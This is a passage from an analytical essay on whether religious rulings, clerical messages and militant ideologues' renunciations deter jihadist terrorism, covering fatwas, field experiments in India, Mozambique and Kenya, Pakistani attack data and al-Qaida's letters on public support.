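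Unlike a general condemnation, these arguments could be accepted even by someone who thought the victims deserved to die. One is that a Muslim whom a non-Muslim country has allowed to live there in safety has in effect made a pact with it, so attacking it would be treachery. Another is that Bin Laden broke his oath of obedience to Mullah Omar, the Afghan Taliban's leader, by provoking the United States into invading. Kamolnick also includes the practical argument that the September 2001 attacks led to the overthrow of a Muslim government and ruined Islam's reputation.

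Kamolnick reproduces online comments that illustrate why a general condemnation of terrorism can leave people dissatisfied. After the Saudi cleric Salman al-Oudah wrote a letter condemning terrorism regardless of motive, readers of a website posted 185 responses over four days. One reader, Naeem, welcomed the letter but asked what Muslims should do about oppression instead, and which kinds of armed jihad they should support. Another reader called this "absolutely valid".

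However, an answer from within the law of jihad has the drawback of permitting some violence. Kamolnick's list allows armed resistance to an occupying army. It also forbids offensive jihad "under present conditions of Muslim weakness", which implies that offensive jihad might become lawful if the balance of power changed. A recruit who accepted the whole argument might refuse to bomb a train in Madrid but join an insurgency against foreign troops. An American official could hardly promote this position in public, and Kamolnick advises the United States to stay out of sight anyway, because the scholars would lose their authority if they seemed to serve its interests.

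### Rulings by thousands of clerics

In June 2016, after militants in Bangladesh had murdered secular writers, foreigners and members of religious minorities, the cleric Fariduddin Masoud published a ruling against such killings, signed by just over 100,000 clerics. Two weeks later, gunmen took hostages at the Holey Artisan Bakery, a café in Dhaka, and killed 20 of them and two police officers. Within a week of that attack, militants attacked police near the Eid gathering where Masoud was due to lead prayers.

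The gunmen had presumably committed themselves before the ruling appeared, so these attacks do not show that it failed. Militant violence in Bangladesh declined afterwards, but the police killed or arrested many militants after the café attack, which explains the decline at least as well as the ruling does.

In January 2018, Pakistan's government published *Paigham-e-Pakistan* ("Message of Pakistan"), a ruling that suicide attacks are forbidden, that only the state may declare jihad and that armed rebellion against Pakistan is unlawful. By the official count, 1,829 clerics signed it. Afghan officials complained that the ruling was limited to Pakistan, arguing that suicide bombing was also a sin in Afghanistan.

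Afghanistan had wanted a wider ruling for years. The High Peace Council, which the Afghan government set up in 2010 to pursue talks with the Taliban, tried to organise a joint conference of Afghan and Pakistani clerics to condemn suicide attacks. The two sides disagreed about the conference's purpose and whether the Taliban should take part, and the council did not get its ruling. Many Pakistani clerics regarded the war against foreign troops in Afghanistan as a legitimate jihad, so they could condemn bombings at home without condemning the Afghan Taliban.

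The Bogor declaration of May 2018 came closer. About 70 scholars from Afghanistan, Pakistan and Indonesia met in Bogor, Indonesia, and declared that suicide attacks on civilians were contrary to Islam. The Taliban evidently thought the meeting could harm their cause, since they had urged clerics to boycott it. The next month, a large assembly of Afghan clerics in Kabul went further and ruled that the war itself had no basis in Islamic law. A suicide bomber attacked the clerics as they left. Islamic State, which rejected their authority, claimed responsibility.

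Clerics can also rule in favour of war. In March 2025 the International Union of Muslim Scholars, which Qaradawi had founded, declared armed jihad against Israel a duty because of the war in Gaza, and called on Muslim governments to intervene. The ruling used the same kind of authority to promote violence, though it did not endorse suicide bombing. Egypt's grand mufti, the country's senior issuer of religious rulings, objected that only a legitimate state could declare jihad. No Muslim government sent an army in response. Prominent clerics may therefore have limited influence over armed conflict, whether they support or oppose it.

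Islam has no central authority that can settle disagreements among clerics. The number of signatures on a ruling can show an undecided person where most scholars stand, but a militant who already distrusts the signers may be no more persuaded by 100,000 of them than by one.

### Experiments with clerical messages

Because researchers cannot assign fatwas to countries at random, they can instead randomly assign people to hear recordings. *Clerical Persuasion and Religious Extremism* (Sharma, 2017), a draft paper, reports one of the most careful tests, conducted in the old city of Lucknow, in northern India, where Sunni and Shia Muslims have rioted against each other since 1906. The Shia are a minority of the city's Muslims and, according to Sharma's interviews and historical sources, see themselves as victims of the Sunni.

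A local Sunni cleric and a local Shia cleric each recorded a five-minute argument against violence, drawing on the Quran and the example of Muhammad. The researchers recruited 1,050 young men from each sect and assigned them at random to hear their own sect's cleric, the other sect's cleric, both or neither. An interviewer then offered each man a wristband reading "Sunni-Shia Unity" for five rupees. About eight hours later, a different interviewer noted whether he was still wearing it, asked whether he would join in violence if a cleric from the other sect insulted his own, and scored how peaceful the answer was.

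| | Sunni, no message | Sunni, own cleric only | Shia, no message | Shia, own cleric only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought the wristband | 42% | 54% | 20% | 16% |
| Wore it about eight hours later | 34% | 46% | 13% | 12% |
| Change in peaceful speech, in standard deviations | – | +0.28 | – | −0.17 |

Among the Sunni, all three effects were statistically significant. Among the Shia, the two small declines in wristband use could easily be due to chance, and the apparent backfire in speech was only marginally significant. The other sect's cleric did not significantly change any of these behaviours in either group. The safest conclusion is that the Shia message did not help. In a smaller experiment with 480 men, Sharma had also found that a clerical message worked better on the Sunni than on the Shia.

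Sharma's explanation is that members of a group that feels threatened want their leaders to defend them. If a cleric tells them to put down their weapons, they conclude that they must protect themselves. This would make delegitimization less effective against al-Qaida, because the people who most believe its central claim, that Muslims are under attack, would be the hardest for a peaceful cleric to persuade.

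The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Sharma did not vary how threatened anyone felt, and used only one cleric for each sect. The sects also differed in other ways. In a separate survey of 60 men, Sunnis rated their cleric's influence at 2.2 on a three-point scale, while Shia rated theirs at 1.7. Sharma considers this difference slight, but on such a short scale it could explain a good part of the result. The message also worked less well on unemployed men, although the difference between the sects remained when Sharma allowed for unemployment.

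Sharma also examined why the message had worked on the Sunni. It strengthened their belief that Islam forbids sectarian violence by 0.18 standard deviations, and their confidence that the Shia would punish their own extremists by 0.28. So the sermon may have changed what listeners expected of their opponents as much as what they believed about religious law.

Researchers in Burkina Faso found a similar problem with a threatened group. They played excerpts from a well-known imam's speech against terrorism to some of 1,457 school pupils. The speech had no detectable effect on support for extremism, perhaps because only 3% of the pupils thought violence could be justified to begin with. But it reduced Mossi pupils' trust in other ethnic groups by about 17 percentage points. The Mossi are the country's politically dominant ethnic group and a frequent target of Islamist attacks, and the speech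 may have reminded these pupils of the people they blamed for the violence. Since the Mossi are dominant and the Shia of Lucknow are a minority, feeling threatened may matter more than minority status.

The most encouraging result comes from Mozambique, where an Islamist insurgency began in the northern province of Cabo Delgado in 2017. For *Preventing Violent Islamic Radicalization*, Vicente and Vilela (2021) worked with the country's main Islamic council, which invited young men from its mosques to classes in the provincial capital. Religious teachers used the Quran and stories of Muhammad's life to answer the insurgents' claims one by one, such as the claim that a Muslim may not work for a non-Muslim government. Other young men received training in business and job-seeking instead.

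The men then played a game in which each could pay to destroy another player's money. The religious classes made them 8 to 9 percentage points less likely to do so. The business training had no such effect, and made participants more likely to expect destructive behaviour from others. The men who took the religious classes also expressed more trust in the state and less support for mixing religion with politics. This is evidence that religious argument can reduce destructive behaviour when better job prospects may not. But these men already attended the council's mosques, so they were probably more willing than most to accept its teaching, and destroying another player's money in a game is very different from joining an insurgency.

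The effect of such messages on actual violence is harder to test. In 2021 Muslim and Christian organisations broadcast a radio campaign for peace across Cabo Delgado, and the Luxembourg research institute LISER describes an analysis of its effect on the number of violent incidents. NOVAFRICA's *Countering Islamic Radicalization in Northern Mozambique* reports that peace messages from local religious leaders can help reduce violence and antisocial behaviour. Violence is a more relevant outcome than a wristband or a game, but an interfaith peace campaign is quite different from a ruling on suicide bombing. Cunha et al. (2025), in *Preventing Religious Radicalization*, registered another trial in the same city, with Quran-based lessons for Muslim teenagers.

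Some results suggest that a message's content matters more than the speaker's religious authority. In *Can religious norms reduce violent attitudes?*, Hager and Sharma (2023) presented norms against violence to 576 Christians and Muslims in a Nairobi neighbourhood with a history of religious conflict. Some of the messages concerned suicide, and the researchers measured attitudes to suicide bombing. The norms reduced violent attitudes by 0.2 standard deviations, but attributing a norm to a religious source did not make it more effective. Participants applied the norms literally. In *Overcoming Intersectarian Divisions through Contact and Leadership*, Chaudhry, Hussain and Rehman (2022) studied 302 Sunni worshippers at 24 mosques in Pakistan, who became more willing to hire Shia plumbers after hearing their imam preach unity and praying alongside Shia volunteers.

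Individual experiments can mislead, since researchers choose the setting and may write up the most striking results. *The Effects of Religious Messages and Endorsements on Political Attitudes* (Sarkar and Coppock, 2026) therefore reanalyses the original data from 43 studies using the same method. On average, religious messages moved people's attitudes 1.1 points in the intended direction on a 100-point scale, compared with no relevant message. The standard error was 0.8, so the true average could be zero. Of 36 estimates, eight were significantly positive and one was significantly negative. The average was about the same when researchers compared religious messages with similar secular ones. Devout people were no more responsive than others.

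Most of these studies were about issues such as immigration or climate change, so the average may not apply to suicide bombing. The effects also varied widely. In Nigeria, for instance, a religious leader's message about forgiving repentant fighters raised support for taking them back by about ten points. Clerics can sometimes persuade people, but a government planning a campaign should not expect an effect that large, and should probably test the message on its intended audience first.

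### Pakistan before and after the 2018 ruling

Pakistan is the best place to look for an effect on attacks, because the government strongly backed the 2018 ruling and researchers have counted attacks there for many years. The ruling mainly targeted the Pakistani Taliban, an armed movement that has fought the Pakistani state since 2007. It is separate from the Afghan Taliban but regards their leader as its own. The figures below come from the annual security reports of the Pak Institute for Peace Studies, a research organisation in Islamabad.

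| Year | Attacks | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,206 | 1,723 |
| 2015 | 625 | 1,069 |
| 2016 | 441 | 908 |
| 2017 | 370 | 815 |
| **2018 (ruling published in January)** | 262 | 595 |
| 2019 | 229 | 357 |
| 2020 | 146 | 220 |
| 2021 | 207 | 335 |
| 2022 | 262 | 419 |
| 2023 | 306 | 693 |
| 2024 | 521 | 852 |
| 2025 | 699 | 1,034 |

Attacks fell by 69% from 2014 to 2017, before the ruling, and by 61% from 2017 to 2020. The average decline slowed from about 33% a year to about 27% a year, so the ruling did not speed it up. The army had launched a large offensive in the tribal district of North Waziristan in June 2014, and the state intensified its campaign after gunmen killed about 150 people, mostly children, at a school in Peshawar that December. The later decline may have been a continuing effect of that campaign. The figures give no evidence that attacks would have levelled off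 without the ruling, though it is possible.

After 2020 the trend reversed, and by 2025 there were nearly five times as many attacks, probably mainly because the Afghan Taliban returned to power in Kabul in August 2021. They freed Pakistani Taliban prisoners and gave the Pakistani group a much safer base across the border. The Pakistani Taliban had also reunited with several splinter factions in 2020. Pakistan's government negotiated with the group in 2022, but the group ended its ceasefire that November. The rise in attacks doesn't show whether Pakistanis had stopped believing the clerics. A ruling could have somewhat reduced the number of willing recruits, but these other changes were large enough to hide the effect.

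The figures are also an imprecise measure of what the clerics condemned, because they cover shootings and roadside bombs as well as suicide attacks. They include attacks by separatists in the province of Balochistan, who are mostly secular nationalists and would have little reason to care about a fatwa. These separatists became much more active in the same period, so part of the increase has nothing to do with religious arguments.

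Some evidence suggests that the Pakistani Taliban's leaders still felt they had to answer the clerics, although attacks rose in both 2023 and 2024. In January 2023 their leader, Noor Wali Mehsud, said in a video that he was ready to listen if scholars believed his jihad had gone astray. He also claimed that Pakistani scholars' own rulings had authorised it. He had some basis for this, because in 2004 several hundred clerics had ruled that soldiers who died fighting militants in South Waziristan did not deserve Muslim funerals. The state was therefore asking people to accept the authority of a profession that had partly supported the militants.

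In July 2024 the government took a harsher approach and ordered officials to call the Pakistani Taliban "Fitna al-Khawarij", roughly "the sedition of the Kharijites". The Kharijites were an early Muslim sect that rebelled against the fourth caliph and declared other Muslims unbelievers, and most Muslims remember them as murderous fanatics. In 2025 attacks rose by a further 34%. The label is very unlikely to have caused the increase, but it gave the group's members no particular reason to stop. It condemned them for belonging to the group, whereas the 2018 ruling had condemned acts that they could give up. The label might work better on people who have not joined. The teachers in Mozambique also called the insurgents Kharijites, and their students became less destructive, though the classes included much more than the label.

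Since so much depends on Afghanistan, a ruling from the Afghan Taliban should carry more weight with the Pakistani Taliban than one from Islamabad. In August 2023 the Afghan defence minister said the Taliban's supreme leader had forbidden Afghans to fight abroad, and that such fighting would be war and not jihad. Attacks in Pakistan still rose by 70% in 2024, and United Nations monitors reported that the Pakistani Taliban were still receiving support in Afghanistan. In December 2025, two months after the two countries' armies had fought along the border, about a thousand Afghan clerics met in Kabul and declared that anyone who went abroad to fight was disobeying the supreme leader. This statement was stronger, and the fighters had more reason to respect the scholars who made it. But it was addressed to Afghans, and most of the Pakistani Taliban are Pakistanis who say they are fighting at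 home.

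## What happens when militants' own ideologues renounce violence?

Militants can dismiss most clerics as outsiders who have never fought or as servants of a government, but they have a harder time dismissing someone who commanded them or wrote the books they studied. Since 1997 several such people have publicly renounced violence, in texts that jihadists call "revisions". *Deterring the Undeterrable* cites some of these reversals as examples of delegitimization.

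### Why listeners might believe a former militant

A former leader already has authority with the people he is addressing. He knows which texts they rely on, so he can answer the reasons they give for fighting. He risks his reputation, his friendships and possibly his life by changing his mind in public, which suggests he means what he says.

Mamdouh Yusuf once headed the military wing of Gamaa Islamiyya, an Egyptian armed group. In an interview quoted in *A World Without Jihad* (Ashour 2008), he said he had rejected the religious arguments against violence when he heard them from rival Islamists and from scholars at al-Azhar. He accepted the same arguments from his own group's founders "because we know their history".

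But many of these ideologues wrote in prison, where a renunciation could earn them better treatment or release, so it is weaker evidence that they changed their minds. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a leader has sincerely renounced violence. A free leader might have a 50% chance of publishing a renunciation if he is sincere and a 5% chance if he is not. By Bayes' rule, seeing one should raise the reader's estimate to (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 71%. For a leader in prison, those chances might be 90% and 60%, and the same text should raise the estimate only to about 27%.

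This discount affects only the reader's judgment of the author. An argument from scripture may be sound regardless of the author's motives, and a reader who knows the texts can check it.

### Gamaa Islamiyya, from 1997

Gamaa Islamiyya ("Islamic Group") was Egypt's largest armed Islamist movement in the 1980s and 1990s. It took part in the 1981 assassination of President Anwar Sadat. MERIP's *What Does the Gama‘a Islamiyya Want Now* (2010) describes its conflict with the security forces in the early 1990s as a "low-grade civil war".

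In July 1997 the group's imprisoned founders declared a unilateral ceasefire, which surprised the government and many of their own commanders. That November, gunmen from the group killed 62 people, most of them foreign tourists, at a temple near Luxor. Ashour found no violence after that by the group's fugitives or the thousands of members the government later released.

The new doctrine came later, in 2002, when the founders published four books against their earlier teaching. They spent ten months touring prisons to explain the books. By 2007 they had written about 25 volumes, two of them criticising al-Qaida. At the prison meetings, members kissed the founders' hands but also asked why the ceasefire had taken so long, what the group would get in return, and what had become of comrades who had died (presumably, whether they still counted as martyrs).

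Ashour reports no splits inside the prisons. The resistance came from abroad. Rifa'i Taha, who headed the group's council in exile, rejected the ceasefire and in 1998 signed bin Laden's declaration of a front against "Jews and Crusaders". The founders ordered him to withdraw, and he did so within a week. They then replaced him. By March 1999 the council in exile had accepted the ceasefire. Three well-known leaders quit, and one later announced that he and Muhammad al-Islambulli, the brother of Sadat's assassin, had joined al-Qaida.

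By 1997 the group was losing badly. Karam Zuhdi, one of the founders, told members they had started fighting in the early 1990s to free 2,000 prisoners, and by the middle of the decade there were 20,000. Former prisoners described regular beatings, rampant tuberculosis and years in solitary confinement. The founders also feared losing control of their followers, as Islamist leaders in Algeria had.

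Even the founders' religious reasoning rested partly on the group's defeat. Nagih Ibrahim, its main ideologue, told prisoners that jihad "is not an end by itself" and that they should change the means if it could not achieve its ends. A follower could accept this and still think violence would be right if it had a better chance of working.

Goerzig (2019), in *Deradicalization Through Double-Loop Learning*, concludes from five of Gamaa Islamiyya's books that the group corrected its methods and also questioned the assumptions behind them (double-loop learning), while al-Qaida corrected only its methods (single-loop learning). The books are good evidence of how Gamaa Islamiyya's founders explained their change of mind but weaker evidence of why it happened, because most of the founders were prisoners when the first books appeared and the state helped to publish them.

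### Dr Fadl and Zawahiri's reply, 2007–2008

Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, who wrote as "Dr Fadl", led al-Jihad, Egypt's second-largest armed group, from 1987 to 1993. Jihadists treated two of his books as standard works. In November 2007, while in an Egyptian prison, he published another book. According to FAS's *Ideological Conflict Puts Al Qaeda on the Defensive*, he declared in it that killing non-combatants, including Christians and Jews, was prohibited and that al-Qaida's war on the West was illegitimate. The journalist Lawrence Wright thought Fadl's arguments "undermined the entire intellectual framework of jihadist warfare".

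By early 2008, most of al-Jihad's factions had followed Fadl in renouncing violence, after lesser commanders had failed to win them over. Al-Jihad was a secret society whose cells often did not know one another until their members met in prison, where it split into more than seven factions. Salih Jahin, who led one of them, had supported a ceasefire since 1997 but could not speak for the others. Two small factions in prison refused to follow Fadl because they rejected his theology. The faction led by Ayman al-Zawahiri, Fadl's successor as head of al-Jihad, had already joined al-Qaida and also refused.

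Zawahiri first ridiculed the text, which Fadl had faxed to newspapers, by asking in a video whether the fax machines in Egyptian jail cells shared a line with "the electric-shock machines". In March 2008 he published a 188-page rebuttal. The next month he answered questions that supporters and others had sent in online, many about killing civilians, and said that any innocent people al-Qaida had killed had died by mistake or out of necessity.

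Analysts disagreed about what the rebuttal meant (UPI 2008). Abdul Hameed Bakier of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, took its length as a sign that al-Qaida was "seriously alarmed". Stephen Ulph of the same institute said al-Qaida's leaders had been arguing with other extremists since the beginning and were "used to it". Bakier is probably right that Zawahiri was worried, since Zawahiri wrote 188 pages rather than relying on the joke about the fax machine.

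### Al-Oudah's rebuke of bin Laden, 2007

Salman al-Oudah (also spelled al-Awdah) was a Saudi preacher rather than a militant commander, but he had something like an insider's standing. He had preached against the American military presence in Saudi Arabia in the early 1990s, the Saudi government had imprisoned him for such criticism, and bin Laden had named him as an important influence. In September 2007, on his website and on television, al-Oudah accused bin Laden of spreading takfir and a culture of suicide bombing. He said he expected no effect on bin Laden and was addressing bin Laden's followers.

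Al-Oudah was a free man, so Zawahiri's joke about electric shocks did not apply to him. In Boston Review in 2011, Fawaz Gerges reported that bin Laden's supporters angrily denounced al-Oudah, and inferred that al-Oudah's comments had stung.

It is less clear whether al-Oudah changed many minds, because opinion had already moved. According to polls that Gerges cites, the share of Jordanians who thought suicide attacks were often or sometimes justified fell from 57% in May 2005 to 23% in July 2007, before al-Oudah's rebuke and before Fadl's book came out. The November 2005 bombings in Amman are a more likely cause. The timing fits better in Pakistan, where support for al-Qaida fell from 33% in August 2007 to 18% the following January. But the former prime minister Benazir Bhutto was assassinated in December 2007, and many Pakistanis blamed militants.

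### Did al-Qaida spend half its airtime defending itself?

In his speech *Assessing the Fight against al-Qaeda*, Ted Gistaro (2008), the senior American intelligence analyst on terrorist groups, said that al-Qaida's senior leaders had devoted "nearly half their airtime" that year to defending the group's legitimacy. *Deterring the Undeterrable* gives the figure as half, citing Shaun Waterman's newspaper story about the speech.

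Wilner therefore rounded the figure up and applied it to the whole organisation. Gistaro did not explain how anyone had measured airtime or decided what counted as a defence. The figure may well be roughly right, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies could check it.

The rest of the speech is less encouraging for the theory. Gistaro said that over the past year al-Qaida had maintained or strengthened key parts of its ability to attack the United States, and that it was as intent on attacking as before. He said it had a stronger safe haven in Pakistan and was training recruits with Western passports. If the defensive broadcasts were a response to delegitimization, al-Qaida's leaders were arguing their case more without reducing their planning of attacks.

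Gistaro attributed the defensive tone to accusations by militant leaders and religious scholars that al-Qaida and its affiliates had broken the Islamic laws of war. But he also said that attacks on Muslim civilians were damaging al-Qaida's image. Brahimi (2010) argues in *Crushed in the Shadows* that these killings undermined bin Laden's case for war, since he claimed to be defending Muslims. The criticism may have mattered mainly because of how much the affiliates had done to provoke it.

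### The Libyan "Corrective Studies", 2009

The Libyan Islamic Fighting Group tried to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in the 1990s, but his forces crushed it by the end of the decade. In 2009 its imprisoned leaders completed the "Corrective Studies", 416 pages of religious and practical argument against several forms of armed action, including terrorism. Some Libyan militants abroad had already joined al-Qaida by then. The government released the leaders in March 2010 as part of a reconciliation process led by Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam.

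In August 2011, during the Libyan revolution, one of those leaders led an attack on Gaddafi's headquarters in Tripoli. Ashour explains in *Deradicalization revisited* that Libya had no working way to settle political conflict peacefully, so a turn away from armed struggle was unlikely to last.

Gaddafi's headquarters was a military target, and Ashour says the group later took part in elections, so calling this a relapse into terrorism would be too simple. But the leaders had rejected armed rebellion when Gaddafi was secure and returned to it once he looked likely to fall, roughly as one would expect if their chances of winning mattered more to them than the studies did.

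### Jemaah Islamiyah, 2024

Jemaah Islamiyah, a separate organisation from the Egyptian group with a similar name, was the Southeast Asian network behind the 2002 Bali bombings, which killed 202 people. On 30 June 2024, sixteen of its senior leaders met in Bogor, Indonesia, and announced that they were dissolving it. According to Reuters' *Southeast Asian militant group Jemaah Islamiyah to be disbanded* (2024), they affirmed their commitment to the Indonesian state and its laws and made promises about what the group's boarding schools would teach.

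Indonesia's counterterrorism agency arranged the event, and several of the group's leaders were in prison, so some suspected coercion or a deal for shorter sentences. Abuza (2024) reviewed the following months in *Jemaah Islamiyah's disbandment appears irreversible* and concluded that the dissolution was real.

The leaders had turned away from violence in Indonesia long before. The Soufan Center (2024), an American research organisation, traces the decision to 2008, when a new leader, Para Wijayanto, put preaching ahead of jihad. In 2009 another senior figure, Abu Rusydan, argued that the group could not survive without support. This is fairly good evidence for one part of the theory, that militant leaders adjust when they fear losing their supporters. It is much weaker evidence on whether they had come to think violence was wrong.

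They may also have kept their original aim. *The Dissolution of Jemaah Islamiyah* (2024), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, warns that the leaders may only be switching tactics. But if former bombers pursued an Islamic state through schools and elections instead, that would still be a success for anyone trying to deter terrorism.

A year later, *One Year After Disbandment* (Sjah, 2025) found that the group's community had shown it was willing to abandon violence. *Governing the Post-Jemaah Islamiyah Ecosystem in Indonesia* (Anam, 2026) adds that the social networks that sustained the organisation still exist, and the government now has to decide how to manage them.

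Terrorism arrests in Indonesia have continued. In October 2026, the police detained 11 people in six provinces (Baharudin, 2026, *Indonesia arrests 11 terrorism suspects in raids across six provinces*). *Indonesia arrests six ISIS-affiliated terror suspects in Central Java* (Antara News, 2026) describes another six arrests. The police linked both groups of suspects to Islamic State, whose followers had no reason to obey Jemaah Islamiyah's leaders.

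### Ashour's conditions

Ashour argues that an armed Islamist group needs four things to give up violence successfully:

- leaders whom the members revere and who can control them,
- state repression,
- inducements, such as better prison conditions, releases or a role in politics, and
- contact, both between leaders and followers and between the group and outsiders.

In this account, repression and contact with outsiders prompt leaders to reassess what they lose by fighting and to revise their view of the world. They then persuade their followers, helped by inducements from the state. Repression alone tends to split a group into factions, some of which become more violent. Ashour's example is Algeria's Armed Islamic Group, which had no leader with enough authority to hold it together.

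Ashour compares failed and successful attempts by the two Egyptian groups.

| Attempt | Leaders | Contact | Repression | Inducements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamaa Islamiyya, before 1997 | Opposed | Limited, run by the government | High | None | Did not begin |
| Gamaa Islamiyya, 1997–2002 | In favour | Present | Varying | Present | Success |
| Al-Jihad, before 2007 | Only some faction leaders in favour | Limited, run by the government | High | None | Failure |
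| Al-Jihad, from 2007 | In favour | Mainly internal | Varying | Present | Success, except for some factions |

The pattern fits the theory, but all four conditions changed between the failures and the successes, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. The reasoning may also be circular if the main evidence that leaders have enough authority is that their followers obeyed them.

Zuhdi said the founders had not coordinated the 1997 ceasefire in Egypt with the government, which at first reacted with suspicion. Prison conditions began to improve in 1998, and large releases started only in 2002. These changes may well have helped the ceasefire last, but they could have prompted it only if the founders were already counting on them.

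Ashour's account implies that governments that kill a militant group's ideologues may remove the only people its members would believe if told to stop fighting. Egypt kept Gamaa Islamiyya's founders alive even after the group tried to assassinate President Hosni Mubarak in 1995. A former Islamist leader told Ashour he thought this was deliberate, and asked who would otherwise "order the grassroots to lay down arms".

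### Did the new doctrine follow defeat?

One explanation of these cases is that leaders came to believe violence was wrong and ended it by convincing their followers. Another is that they had already lost, and new doctrine let them stop without simply surrendering.

The timing suggests that the leaders stopped because they had been defeated. None of the groups described here renounced violence while it was winning. Gamaa Islamiyya's attacks ended more than four years before its founders published their books. The Libyans wrote theirs about a decade after Gaddafi had beaten them, and Jemaah Islamiyah dissolved itself 16 years after it turned away from violence at home.

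A group can also stop fighting without any new doctrine. Algeria's Islamic Salvation Army declared a ceasefire in 1997 and had disarmed by 2000. Its leaders issued statements justifying the decision but, unlike the Egyptians, wrote no books to replace their old ideology. Ashour also cites a RAND study of 268 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006, which found that 43% ended by joining ordinary politics. Most of that 43% presumably did so without revising their theology.

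The case for doctrine is stronger for followers. Yusuf admitted that when the ceasefire was announced he "was not convinced at all" but felt he had to obey. He became convinced only after hearing the founders' arguments in person. Obedience was enough to stop the fighting while most members were in prison, but conviction may have mattered more once the government had released thousands of them.

Defeat and belief are also hard to separate in people who think God takes sides. Yusuf treated losing as evidence about what God wanted. He reasoned that if God had supported the group, its members and their families would not have suffered so much, so there must have been something "theologically wrong" with fighting the government.

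The best test of a renunciation is a new opportunity to fight. When Mubarak fell in 2011, Gamaa Islamiyya formed a political party, took part in elections and held rallies against sectarian violence. This suggests that its members had not merely been waiting for the police to weaken. But they could now seek power peacefully, which gave them a practical reason not to fight. The Libyans had no such option until Gaddafi was gone.

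Comparing individual members could provide better evidence. Gamaa Islamiyya's founders visited Egypt's prisons over ten months, so some prisoners heard them much earlier than others. If the government had released otherwise similar men before and after the founders reached their prisons, a researcher could compare how many in each group returned to violence. A lower rate among those who had heard the arguments would suggest that the doctrine itself restrained people. If the rates were the same, defeat, obedience and the prospect of staying out of prison would probably be enough to explain why members gave up violence.

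## Do militant leaders hold back for fear of losing support?

Most of the militants who renounced violence had already lost their wars, so we can learn little from their books about how leaders weigh public opinion while they are still fighting. During their war, al-Qaida's leaders discussed public opinion in private letters, some of which American forces intercepted or captured.

### Zawahiri's letter to Zarqawi

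In July 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote a letter to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, whose men in Iraq were bombing Shia civilians and filming themselves beheading hostages. Zawahiri told him that, after God's help, the support of ordinary Muslims was their strongest weapon. He wrote that even Muslims who admired Zarqawi would never accept the films, and that Zarqawi could shoot his captives instead.

Zawahiri therefore objected to how killing the hostages looked, not to the killing itself. Similarly, he expected a clash with the Shia sooner or later, and mainly doubted that Zarqawi needed to start it then. ODNI (2005), the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, released the letter and listed among its main points the need for popular support "at least until jihadist rule has been established".

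Zawahiri wanted to avoid a particular kind of killing because he expected an audience to condemn it. This is good evidence that he feared losing support, which is all that deterrence requires. It is poor evidence that he thought the killing was wrong, and he would presumably have dropped his objection once al-Qaida no longer needed that audience.

Zarqawi's group called Zawahiri's letter an invention, and Terrorism Focus' *Is al-Zawahiri’s Letter to al-Zarqawi a Fake?* raised the possibility of forgery within weeks. A second letter, which American and Iraqi forces found after killing Zarqawi in June 2006, makes forgery unlikely. In it, an al-Qaida leader called Atiyah told Zarqawi that Zawahiri's letter was genuine and that he should study it closely. Governments at war with al-Qaida released the two letters, so a determined sceptic could reject them both.

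It is harder to tell whether Zarqawi disobeyed Zawahiri. According to *Al Qaeda Leader's Letter Questions Zarqawi Tactics* (Garamone 2005), American forces intercepted the letter before it reached Zarqawi. He may not have known what Zawahiri thought when he declared all-out war on Iraq's Shia that September. The Americans published the letter in October, and from then on he could have read it in a newspaper.

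Zawahiri was also in a weak position to give orders. In the letter he asked for money, because al-Qaida's leaders in hiding had lost much of their funding. Zarqawi had fighters, income and fame, so he had little to fear from a superior who needed his help.

### The Amman hotel bombings

On 9 November 2005, about a month after the letter became public, Zarqawi's bombers attacked three hotels in Amman, Jordan. One bomber blew himself up in a ballroom during a wedding. Counts of the dead range from 57 to just over 60, partly because some include the bombers. Most of the victims were Jordanian Muslims.

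Thousands of Jordanians marched against Zarqawi, and members of his own clan disowned him in newspaper advertisements. Nine days after the attack, he released a recording denying that the bombers had aimed at the wedding. He evidently thought he had to explain himself, although he also threatened Jordan's king in the same recording.

Two sets of polls measured the change in opinion. Pew Research Center's *The Great Divide* (2006) compares surveys from May 2005 and spring 2006. Terrorism Focus' *Jordanian Poll Indicates Erosion of Public Support for al-Qaeda* reports on a University of Jordan poll from the first week of December 2005, less than a month after the bombings, which the university compared with a poll from 2004.

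| Opinion in Jordan | Before | After | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide bombing of civilians is often or sometimes justified (Muslims only) | 57% | 29% | Pew |
| Some confidence in bin Laden | 60% | 24% | Pew |
| Bin Laden's al-Qaida is a "legitimate resistance group" | 67% | 20% | University of Jordan |
| Bin Laden's al-Qaida is a terrorist group | 11% | 49% | University of Jordan |
| The September 2001 attacks were terrorism | 35% | 61% | University of Jordan |
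| Attacks on American forces in Iraq are not terrorism | 69% | 64% | University of Jordan |

The bombings very probably caused most of this fall in support. Support for suicide bombing in Jordan had risen from 43% in 2002 to 57% in 2005, so the fall reversed a trend. In most of the other Muslim countries the Pew Research Center surveyed, support for terrorism had already been declining before the bombings.

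Jordanians turned sharply against killing civilians but, as the last row of the table shows, hardly changed their minds about killing American soldiers. Public disapproval of this kind may therefore not be enough to end a war, since Zarqawi could have kept much of their sympathy by attacking only military targets in Iraq, as Zawahiri would have preferred.

It is much less clear that the outcry restrained anyone. Zarqawi's group carried out no second attack on that scale in Jordan, but that may be because Jordanian police arrested many suspects, hotels installed scanners, and Jordan's intelligence service helped the Americans hunt for Zarqawi. The group's violence in Iraq worsened. In February 2006 it blew up a revered Shia shrine in Samarra, and the sectarian violence that followed killed tens of thousands of people.

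Bin Laden did not regain Jordanians' confidence either. *Osama bin Laden Largely Discredited Among Muslim Publics in Recent Years* (Pew Research Center, 2011) reports that 24% of Jordanian Muslims had confidence in him in 2006 and 13% in 2011. *Declining Support for bin Laden and Suicide Bombing* (Horowitz, 2009) gives 28% for 2009. Al-Qaida's branch in neighboring Iraq kept killing Muslims in those years, so Jordanians had little reason to change their minds. Still, a leader watching these figures might have concluded that he could not recover a lost reputation and had little left to protect.

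### Atiyah's orders

Atiyah wrote to Zarqawi soon after the Amman bombings, while visiting al-Qaida's leaders in the Pakistani region of Waziristan. Atiyah had lived through the Algerian civil war of the 1990s, when Islamist insurgents seemed close to taking power and then massacred so many civilians that the population turned on them. He wrote of the insurgents, "Their enemy did not defeat them, but rather they defeated themselves".

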